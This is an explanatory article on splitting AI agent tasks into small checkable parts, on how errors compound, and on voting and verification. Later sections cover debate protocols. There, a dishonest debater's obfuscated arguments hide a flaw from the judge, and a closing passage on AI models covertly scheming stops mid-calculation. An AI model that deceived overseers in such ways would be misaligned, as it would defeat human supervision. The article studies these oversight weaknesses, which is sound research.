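# Splitting AI agents' tasks into small checkable parts: whether it makes results more reliable, and how a split is judged

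## What it means to split a task into small checkable parts

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web search or a calculator. The longer the task, the more chances the agent has to go wrong. Many builders therefore divide the task into small subtasks, have a model do each one separately, check each result and then combine them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly advises customers in *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* to give every agent one narrow function with a fixed format for its input and output. This kind of advice is popular, but it is less clear whether following it makes the final result more reliable.

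Suppose an agent must report the median price, in euros, of ten products on a list. It has to find a page for each product, read the price, convert it if it is in another currency, sort the ten amounts, and average the fifth and sixth to get the median. Splitting this work product by product gives up to 32 subtasks: ten searches, ten readings, up to ten conversions, one sort and one average.

That list, together with how its items depend on one another and the rule for combining their results, is a *decomposition* of the task. Whoever draws it up is the *decomposer*, and whoever carries out a subtask is a *solver*; either can be a person or a model. There is a *dependency* between two subtasks when one can't be done without the other's result. A solver can convert the price of product 7 only after that price has been read, and can sort the amounts only once all ten are available, but the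 work on product 7 doesn't depend on product 6. *Recombination* means putting the subtask results together into the final result, here by sorting and averaging them. *Granularity* is how finely the decomposer divides the task. One solver could do everything, ten solvers could each take a product from search to euro amount, or 32 solvers could each do a single step.

A person can decide in advance how to split a task, which suits tasks with a known procedure. A model can also plan the split when the task arrives, or a person can outline it and leave the model to fill in the details. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys all three approaches and notes that a fixed split removes the need for the model to plan and makes results vary less, but cannot adapt to an unusual input.

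### When a part counts as atomic

Builders call the smallest subtasks atomic, but they use the word in several ways. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), written at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, gives a strict definition. It represents a task as a graph of actions, with an arrow wherever one action needs another's output. An action is atomic if it meets three conditions. Minimality means that the action can't be divided further into pieces that make sense. Verifiability means that someone can determine objectively whether a proposed output is right for a given input. Functional determinism means that the input fixes a single correct output, given perfect reasoning.

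Converting a price is an example of a small checkable part. At a stated rate of 160 yen to the euro, 14,900 yen is 93.125 euros. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and the task isn't worth dividing further. But the amount falls exactly halfway between two cents, and common rounding rules give different answers (93.13 or 93.12). To ensure there is only one correct answer, the designer has to write both the exchange rate and the rounding rule into the subtask.

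Choosing which pages to trust is not a checkable part, because two careful people could choose differently without either making a mistake. For example, a manufacturer, a reseller and a price-comparison site may show three prices for one product. A designer can divide the choice into smaller questions, such as whether the seller is genuine, whether the page is current and whether it shows the same model, but someone then has to judge how much weight to give each answer. The designer can make the choice checkable by deciding in advance to always use the manufacturer's price, but that rule may be wrong for some products.

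Other definitions require less. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the instructions for an agent that fixes software bugs define an atomic subtask as exactly one tool call. Reading lines 100 to 150 of a file qualifies, but finding and reading the relevant function does not, because it takes two calls. By that definition, opening a web page is atomic even if the choice of page is doubtful. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) suggest a different definition, the most work a model can do in one go before the text it has already written degrades its reasoning. That amount probably differs from model to model, and nobody has measured how it grows with model size.

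Small and checkable are different properties, so it helps to have a separate term for each. An *atomic subtask* is one the designer chooses not to divide further, small enough for one model call or one simple action. A subtask is *verifiable* if a stated test can judge its result right or wrong without anyone redoing the whole task. The currency conversion is both atomic and verifiable, while the choice of page can be atomic without being verifiable.

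### Separate calls and reasoning in one call

A model given the whole price task in one prompt will usually still break it up, writing out its reasoning one product at a time in text called a chain of thought. Everything it has written stays in its context, the text it can draw on as it continues. Explicit splitting instead gives each subtask a separate model call, so the solver for the yen conversion receives only an amount, a rate and a rounding rule.

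*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared these arrangements on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. In one arrangement, the model reasoned in an ordinary chain of thought. In another, it wrote and answered subquestions within one call. In factored decomposition, the model listed subquestions and answered the ones that did not depend on others, each in isolation. It then revised the list in light of the answers and repeated the process until it had enough to answer the original question.

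Ordinary chain of thought got 86.0% right, subquestions in one call got 85.6%, factored decomposition got 81.8%, and worked examples with no written reasoning got 79.7%. The two subquestion methods differ mainly in whether the answers come from separate contexts, so using separate contexts probably caused most of the 3.8-point drop between them.

Answering subquestions in isolation also reduced the effect of misleading cues. In one test of whether the written reasoning reflected what led the model to its answer, Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought, but by 3.6 with factored decomposition. It fell by 16.0 when the subquestions were answered in a single call, so writing the parts down separately did not protect against the cue while the model could still see it.

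### The case for splitting

Four separate claims make up the case, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The most common argument for splitting a task is that each step becomes easier. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends chaining calls, with each call using the previous one's output, when a task divides cleanly into fixed subtasks. This takes longer but improves accuracy, because each call has less to do. The argument weakens as models improve. In 2024, Anthropic's *Chain prompts* advised splitting because Claude might not consistently follow a prompt with too many instructions. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* said that Claude handles most multistep reasoning internally, but that separate calls are still useful when a developer needs to inspect intermediate results or enforce a particular sequence.

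Patel and colleagues do not claim that dividing a task makes its steps easier, either. In their breakdown of what each component contributes, the error rate per action stays at 5.0% when the task is divided, and the improvement comes from having several models vote on each part. But the unchanged 5.0% looks more like an assumption than a measurement, because an appendix calculates the later error rates from a formula that takes 5% as its input.

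Another claim for splitting a task is that each solver sees less distracting material. A single call that reads ten product pages also keeps their reviews, accessories and prices for other products in its context. Golikov and colleagues tested the effect by having models solve several unrelated competition mathematics problems in one query and scoring only the last. All five open-weights models (models whose files anyone can download and run), from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. In the models whose inner workings they traced, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, so the value of a clean context depends on the model. Anthropic still builds the idea into its coding tool. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes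 a subagent as an isolated copy of the model that does a side task in its own context and returns only the result.

Splitting a task is also meant to catch errors where they arise. If the agent takes the price of product 4 to be in the wrong currency and then reports a median of 412 euros, nobody can spot the mistake from the median alone. A check right after the agent reads the price could catch it by looking for that amount and that currency sign on the page. How much this helps depends on the check, since one that tests only format will pass a wrong price as long as it is a well-formed number. AWS accordingly tells developers to test whether an agent's output is correct in meaning, on representative inputs, before they deploy the agent.

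The last claim is that a failed part can be redone alone. If the page for product 4 does not load, the agent can try it again without redoing the other nine. This works for reading prices, because reading changes nothing, but it works less well for actions. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that a tool call can time out after the request has already gone through, in which case a retry repeats the action. An agent ordering the ten products could order one of them twice. They propose checking whether the intended effect has already happened before retrying, and attaching a key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. They tested this in a simulated environment with injected failures.

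### The case against

Splitting gives a system more places to fail. It does not add any currency conversions, since a single call has to do those too, but it does add hand-offs. One solver returns 14,900 and leaves out the word "yen", and the next takes the figure for euros. (A median forgives one slip like that fairly well. A total would not.)

Context also gets lost between the parts. A solver that sees only "$49" cannot tell whether the page was American or Canadian, while a model that saw the whole page would probably have noticed. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues prepared their prompts, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, so they had to add examples to correct it. A decomposer can pass along more context, but each addition makes the solver's context less clean, and clean context was one reason for splitting the task.

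The third objection is that splitting can add time and expense. Ordinary software can specify thousands or even millions of subtasks in far less time than it takes to run them. *APWA* (2026), a design for running many agent subtasks in parallel, is based on the observation that language models reverse this, because a model can need seconds to write out a single subtask. The design therefore uses a template that the system fills in many times, which would work well for the ten conversions but poorly for ten unrelated errands. Golikov and colleagues expect very fine division to add a lot of overhead from summarising progress and clearing context, and suspect that it may also interrupt reasoning that needs to be continuous. Splitting can also save money if easy parts go to cheaper models, and Patel and colleagues report an 80% saving on that basis.

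Finally, the split itself may be wrong. Models sometimes leave out a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one, as Yang and colleagues note, and people do too. None of the 32 subtasks above is to check whether prices include sales tax, so no solver is responsible for noticing if five of the pages show prices with tax and five without. In that case, the median would mean very little.

### Where the idea came from

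Software engineers debated much of this half a century ago. By 1970 textbooks recommended dividing programs into modules that separate groups could write and test, so that a fault would be traceable to one module. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, observed that people usually said nothing about how to choose the modules. He divided a small program in two ways. The program rotates each line of a text so that every word in turn comes first, then prints all the rotated lines in alphabetical order. One division followed the flowchart, with a module for each processing step. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores its lines in memory.

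Both designs work and consist of small, manageable parts, but changing how the program stores its lines means rewriting every module of the flowchart design and only one module of the other. Parnas was judging how easily people could change and understand a program, so his conclusion does not apply directly to whether an agent gets the right answer. Still, the price decomposition is the kind of flowchart division he advised against.

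The idea had reached AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, by 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers assembled from its own answers to easier subquestions. Researchers doing related work on "factored cognition" asked how much thinking people can do when each of them sees only a small part of a problem. These approaches were attractive because they might let people supervise work too large for any one of them to judge as a whole. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole. They accepted this because the division only had to help a little for training purposes, whereas someone paying for a working agent would need it to help more.

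Agent builders have since adopted the engineers' argument almost unchanged. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) argues that defining jobs separately stops unverified assumptions from spreading from one agent to the next. Dividing the work into small parts has also let one system complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error.

The steps of a puzzle like that are already known. For most tasks they aren't, so judging a decomposition means asking both whether the solvers did their parts well and whether those were the right parts. Checks, votes and retries help with the solvers' work. They don't help with the price task if two of the ten entries are the same product under different names. In that case, every page can be genuine, every conversion correct to the cent and the sort in order, but the agent still reports the median of a list that counts one product twice.

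## How errors add up over many steps and how voting reduces them

The per-step success rate, p, is the probability that a solver does one step correctly. If a task has s steps that must all be right, and errors on different steps are independent, the solver completes the task correctly with probability p^s, which falls quickly as s grows. A solver that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error. Over a million steps, its chance is less than 1 in 10^434.

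Errors add up in shorter tasks too. Patel and colleagues calculate that an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 90.4% chance of completing ten steps without an error and a 36.6% chance of completing a hundred. It would complete the 32 steps of the price task without an error about 72% of the time. The chance falls to 50% after 69 steps, or after 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

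Splitting the task doesn't change this product. If a solver does 1,000 steps in ten calls of 100 steps each, each call succeeds with probability p^100, and all ten succeed with probability (p^100)^10 = p^1000. Hand-offs that can fail lower the chance of success. With one hand-off per step, and steps and hand-offs each 99.9% reliable, it drops from 37% to about 14%.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general rule that a chain of dependent stages is never more reliable than its weakest stage and, without correction, only gets less reliable as it gets longer. Splitting a task can still help, because the rule compares a chain with its own stages, not with a single call doing the same work. Splitting may raise p, for instance by removing distracting material from the context, or it may create points where a check can catch an error before later steps use it.

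Splitting a task over several levels creates more places where errors can occur. If each task is divided into three and the division goes four levels deep, there are 81 subtasks at the bottom and 40 recombinations above them. If each of these 121 operations is right 99% of the time, the final result is right about 30% of the time.

Real tasks can succeed more often than p^s predicts. If errors tend to occur in the same runs, more runs have no errors at all. For 32 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, Aksu's bounds put the chance of an error-free run between 68% and 99%. Independent errors would give 72%, near the bottom of that range. Some errors also don't harm the final result.

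### Watchmakers and vacuum tubes

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained the value of stable parts with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts and have to put down their work when the telephone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls to pieces. Hora puts together subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies, and when the telephone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

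Simon supposes one chance in a hundred of an interruption while either man adds a part. Tempus then gets through all 1,000 parts in about 44 attempts per million, which is the compounding formula again, while Hora completes nine out of ten of his small assemblies. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Simon multiplies the ratios, allows for the 111 assemblies, and finds that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon's shortcut charges Hora five parts per attempt when most of his attempts run to ten. Tempus still loses his shop.)

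Hora's method works because he notices every interruption and loses only time to it. Any watch he finishes is a good one. An agent faces the same kind of trouble when a web page fails to load. But if it picks up a price in the wrong currency, it doesn't notice the error and uses that price in the next part of the task.

Silent errors are a harder problem. Von Neumann (1952) addressed them in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He imagined a machine whose components each occasionally give a wrong signal, with no outward sign. Along a chain of such components, errors build up until the output is as likely to be wrong as right. His remedy was to run three copies and add a component that passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with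 probability 3η² − 2η³, so copies that are wrong 1% of the time give a majority that is wrong 0.03% of the time.

But the component that takes the majority vote can fail too. Von Neumann showed that if components fail more than one time in six, repeated voting can't stop errors from building up. The construction he could prove works for any network needed a failure rate below 0.73%. Even then, the output is no more reliable than the last component it passes through. The method also triples the hardware for each added step, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 components.

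To get round these limits, von Neumann replaced each line with a bundle of lines carrying the same signal, and counted the signal as clear only if at least 93% of the lines agreed. In his example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and a component failure rate of 0.5% would need 14,000 copies of every line to run for eight hours between errors. That was impractical in 1952, but making the bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. For a simple memory circuit, he expected the necessary bundle size to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

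Agent builders have one advantage because ordinary software counts their votes. It practically never miscounts, so the last component no longer limits reliability.

### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, apply this kind of error correction to language models. They assign one step to each model call, sample each step repeatedly, and accept an answer once it has k more votes than any other. They assume a bad case in which all the wrong samples agree, so each sample gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer with probability 1 − p.

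The chance that the right answer wins follows from pairing up the possible votes. Suppose the right answer wins by w + k votes to w. Any particular sequence of votes like that has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is, so the right answer is that many times as likely to win as to lose. One of the two has to win eventually, and therefore

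P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.9, for example, right votes are nine times as common as wrong ones, and with k = 3 the right answer wins 9³ = 729 times for each time it loses. A task of s steps needs s wins in a row:

P(task right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3, about one step in a billion is still wrong after voting, so a million-step task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.99 and the same lead, about one step in a million is wrong, and the success rate falls to 36%. Increasing k to 4 raises it to 99%.

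At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the margin makes a wrong step 99 times rarer, so a task can have 99 times as many steps with the same total chance of failure. The required margin k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. To keep the total chance of failure to a small δ, k has to be about ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up.

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, an average gain of 2p − 1. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, and a task of s steps takes s times that. Since the required lead k grows as ln s, the expected total number of votes grows as s ln s. The table lists the smallest leads that give at least a 90% chance of completing a million steps.

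| Per-step success rate p | Lead k | Samples per step, on average | Chance of completing a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 99.0% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 97.7% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 | 91% |

Voting until one answer leads by a set margin also works better than taking a fixed number of votes. At the 5% error rate that Patel and colleagues assume, a majority vote of five samples is wrong just over 0.1% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three is wrong about 0.015% of the time and needs only 3.3 samples on average, because most votes end after three samples. Patel and colleagues get some of this benefit by asking for more samples, up to 13, when the first votes disagree.

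So far each call has done one step. If it does m steps, and two votes agree only when the whole sequences match, a call gets everything right with probability p^m. The likeliest rival is a sequence with a single error, which has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The right sequence is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as that rival, so the same lead is enough. But most samples of a long sequence match neither of them, and only a share p^(m−1) is any use. With c as the cost of generating one step, the expected cost becomes

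c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

which grows exponentially in m. At p = 0.99, doing ten steps per call multiplies the cost by 1.09, a hundred steps by 2.7, and a thousand by about 23,000.

By this formula, ten steps per call cost only 9% more than one, though a thousand would be far too expensive. That is a reason to keep calls small, but not necessarily to split as finely as possible, which is what Meyerson and colleagues conclude. The formula also leaves out the fixed cost of a call, mainly the instructions, which the developer pays for each time. If the instructions cost as much as generating nine steps, grouping steps in tens is nearly five times cheaper than sending them singly. However, the formula assumes that p stays the same however long the call is. Longer calls may make each step less reliable for some models, as the distraction that Golikov and colleagues measured suggests, and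 that would favor smaller calls.

### What the voting formula takes for granted

To split a task this way, someone has to know the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues treat the definition of a step as given and write the strategy for solving their puzzle into every prompt. They leave open how a system could find a good decomposition by itself. A person can write down the procedure for the price task beforehand, but not the one for fixing an unfamiliar bug, because the result of one test determines what to try next.

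Counting votes also requires answers that match exactly. Two calls that move the same disk to the same peg match, but two correct currency conversions can differ by a cent because of rounding and split the vote, and two working programs rarely match character for character. Patel and colleagues instead group answers by similarity of meaning, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge which answers are equivalent. Either method makes the counting fallible again, which was von Neumann's difficulty.

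The formula assumes that samples of the same step are independent and that every step has the same p. Von Neumann made the same simplification, and said it would be more realistic to let failures depend on each other and on the state of the machine. Sampling a model repeatedly with the same prompt can come close to independence on a single step. A common p is harder to defend, because an average hides the worst steps. A chain of 999,999 perfect steps and one hopeless step still fails, even though its average p is very close to 1.

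The last assumption is that p exceeds one half. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting with k = 3 is right about 23% of the time, and with k = 10 about 2%. This happens because voting favors the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. One such step in a million is enough to make the whole task fail, and raising k to make the other steps more reliable makes that step less reliable.

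The threshold is one half only because the wrong samples all agree. If 40% of samples were right and the other 60% were split evenly among six different wrong answers, the right answer would still be the most common, and voting would select it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how much voting improves accuracy on whole questions. They tested 13 open-weights models, from 3 to 20 billion parameters, with up to 30 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five samples was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is right, and for these models that share was barely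 higher than single-sample accuracy.

The scores were probably low largely because the models had to give their answer before their reasoning. The models were also small. A stronger model's most common answer would be wrong on fewer questions, but voting would still not correct those.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

On many of those problems, the samples included a right answer, but nothing picked it out. A check that tests each answer against the facts can find the right one, even if the check sometimes makes mistakes.

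Suppose a check accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, and the solver tries again after every rejection. Let p be 0.99, and let the check catch 90% of errors (α = 0.1) and wrongly reject 5% of correct answers (β = 0.95). Of 10,000 answers, 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. The check accepts 9,405 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted answers is about 0.11%, down from 1%. In general, an accepted answer is right with probability

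r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Aksu expresses the same result in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A check multiplies the odds by β/α, which here is 9.5, raising them from 99:1 to about 940:1. If every step in a chain is checked, r replaces p and the success rate is r^s. Over 100 steps, that is 90%, compared with 37% without checks. Over 1,000 steps, it is 35%, compared with 0.004%. A second check of the same quality would raise the 35% to 89%, provided the two checks make mistakes independently.

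Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly just adds work. This check accepts about 94% of answers, so a step takes 1.06 tries on average. But if every rejection ended the task, a 1,000-step chain would almost never finish. With at most three tries per step, it would get stuck 18% of the time, and with at most five, less than 0.1% of the time.

A check can raise the success rate even when the solver is wrong more often than right, which voting can't do. On the step with p = 0.4, where requiring a ten-vote lead lowered the success rate to 2%, one such check raises it to 86% and two independent ones raise it to 98%. But the check must be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If α equals β, the odds don't change, however many times the check runs. A test of whether a price is in the right format comes close to this case, because a price in the wrong currency usually has the right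 format too.

When a solver is weak, checking can also need far fewer calls than voting. For a solver that is right 55% of the time, Aksu calculates that five independent checks with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 reach 99.9% in a few dozen calls, while voting needs about 1,400. The figure for voting comes from a cautious bound on a vote of fixed size. Stopping the vote once one answer leads by 35 gives the same reliability in about 350 calls, so the advantage of checking is closer to tenfold than the hundredfold Aksu suggests.

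Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, simulates the same comparison with somewhat better checks (β/α = 6). Two checks raise the 55% solver's accuracy to 97.8% in 7.4 calls, while a majority vote of five reaches only 59.1%. The simulation draws right and wrong answers at preset rates, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real models. It also assumes several good checks that fail on different answers, which are the hardest thing to obtain.

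### Splitting only where a check is possible

The placement of a check matters as much as its quality. Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, and a task has 1,000 steps. If a perfect check examines only the final result, the solver will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps, before one passes. With a perfect check after every step, it needs about 1,010 steps. In the first case the solver has to start over after any error, as Tempus did after each phone call, while in the second it repeats only a small part of the work, as Hora did. The solver needs the check because errors, unlike phone calls, can go unnoticed.

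Relying on an imperfect check at the end is both slow and unreliable. Nearly every attempt contains an error by then, so even a check that catches 90% of wrong results accepts far more wrong results than right ones. With the values of α and β used above, about 0.04% of the accepted results would be right.

For this reason, the planner in Aksu's design divides a task only if the parts are independent or clearly ordered and each part has its own check. It also adds a check for the recombination step. If it can't find such a split, it leaves the task whole and checks the result, because a split without checks adds stages that can fail but no way to catch the failures.

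By Aksu's figures, if a solver succeeds 55% of the time, recombination works 90% of the time, and each split makes three subtasks, the unchecked success rate is 15% after one level of splitting and 0.3% after two. In a tree of 121 operations four levels deep, seven independent checks on every operation would hold the total error to 1% if β/α is 4, but that many independent checks could be hard to find.

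*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a similar condition, called contract-first decomposition. Under this rule, an agent may hand over a subtask only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the subtask is split until the pieces suit the available checks, such as unit tests or formal proofs.

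So when nobody can check a part, one design calls for splitting it further and the other for leaving it whole. Splitting works when the part is just too big. A page of forty figures is tedious to check at once, but each figure is easy to look up. Splitting helps much less with deciding which of three conflicting prices to trust, because that takes judgement however finely the task is divided. Leaving the part whole works only if the whole can be checked. A program often can be, because anyone can run it against tests even if nobody has specified what its inner pieces should do.

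Both rules rest on argument rather than on trials with real agents. Some work also can't be checked well, however small the parts are. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent assign parts that need human judgement to people, who are slower and cost more.

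## Why correct parts may not give a correct whole

The formulas so far treat a task as correct once every step is correct. But the subtasks may leave out something the task required, or their results may not support the conclusion drawn from them.

### Requirements that belong to no part

Suppose an agent must book a flight and a hotel for at most €600 in total. Flights cost €200 or €350, and hotels cost €250 or €400. Three of the four combinations stay within the budget, but the more expensive flight and the more expensive hotel together cost €750.

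Now suppose one solver books the flight and another books the hotel, with a separate check on each price. The flight check has to accept €350, because that flight and the cheaper hotel make a valid trip. The hotel check has to accept €400, because that hotel and the cheaper flight also make a valid trip. Both checks therefore pass the €750 trip, which is over budget. No pair of separate checks can sort all four trips correctly, because the budget limits the total and each check covers only one price.

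The designer could give each solver a limit of €300. Every trip that passes would then stay within the budget, but the agent could no longer book two of the three valid trips. Checking the sum after recombination is better and takes almost no computation.

However, a check on the whole covers only the requirements that someone has written down, so nothing in the price task would catch a mix of prices with and without sales tax. Coverage scores have the same limit, because they measure the share of a task's requirements that its subtasks address, and someone has to list those requirements first.

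Alignment researchers met a version of this problem in debate, a proposed method for judging questions that are too hard for the judge alone. Two AI systems defend different answers and break their arguments into smaller claims. One disputed claim goes on to the next round, and the human judge rules only on the last and smallest claim. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described trials in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer the claims support when taken together, so that a debater can challenge how the claims are combined like any other subtask.

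### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano could not fix another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error without either debater knowing where the error is.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and make two claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. (Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly splitting the range.) As the debate moves to narrower ranges, almost every range the judge looks at contains no factor.

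The same trick works in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F", which together prove F. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, with new statements. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time, and would have to check 922 for a 90% chance of finding it.

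Checking every claim would expose the error, but debate is meant for arguments too large to check in full. The judge also can't identify a flawed argument by its length, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano worked on two honest arguments about physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the structure expanded. If one debater says there is a mistake but can't point to it, the judge has no good way to tell whether that is true.

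They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. They expect the same limit to apply to iterated amplification. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, and they could construct such examples for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the examples don't show how often an expert would miss one.

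A decomposer can replace an easy question with harder ones by accident. For example, it might turn a quick test of whether a number is prime into a search for its factors.

### A debate that allows for uncertainty

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the supporting argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the subclaim in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges what is left.

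Rewards depend on the estimator's consistency. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains in proportion to the gap if it named the gap's direction correctly, and otherwise loses by the same proportion. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the new estimates. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Gains and losses are larger in later rounds, so an estimator that lies early and stays consistent only for a while ends up worse off.

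Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each one a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, which gives the main claim a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high does no better. The prover can gain on average only if it knows which subclaim is false, and the estimator can guard against that by consulting a copy of the prover.

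This defence also lets an estimator cast doubt on a correct argument by lowering many probabilities slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's decomposition to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

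For example, suppose a claim rests on three true subclaims. If it needs all three, the errors can occur on different occasions, so the conclusion can be wrong with probability 3ε, and ρ is 3. If any two are enough, the conclusion is wrong only when at least two errors coincide, which happens with probability at most 1.5ε, so ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

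They prove two results:

- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its decomposition is stable, an honest prover earns at least a set amount on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average earnings to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

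Together, these results mean that a prover trained against good estimators does best by answering correctly. The second result doesn't need stability, so without stability the protocol can reject a correct argument, but it still doesn't reward a false one on average.

A stable decomposition also reduces the number of debates needed for training. In a ten-round debate with three subclaims per round, following subclaims at random takes about 59,000 runs before it can be expected to find a single flaw. If any two of the three subclaims are enough to establish the claim at every level, the number for prover-estimator debate is about 58, ignoring constant factors. But each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by more than eight, so the prover has to divide claims into only a few parts at a time.

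The results assume that the human judges the smallest claims correctly and that the estimator has access to the prover's abilities. They also hold only on average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find such an estimator another way, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future experiments. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

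The protocol helps least with the chains described in the previous section, where every step must be right, because ρ then equals the number of subclaims and the protocol loses its advantage over a random search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would leave out long arguments that are correct but fragile and that nobody can write as formal proofs. Such arguments were part of what worried Barnes and Christiano.

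### Evidence that shares an assumption

Many pieces of evidence make a weaker case when they depend on the same assumption. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, give an example in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), where AI agents research whether the next model is safe. In the example, ten papers each give evidence that the model isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they can all mislead at once.

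Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model is 50% likely to be scheming before any evidence is considered, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes. If the papers' shared theory is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. With a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, each paper can correctly report that a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing its test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1).

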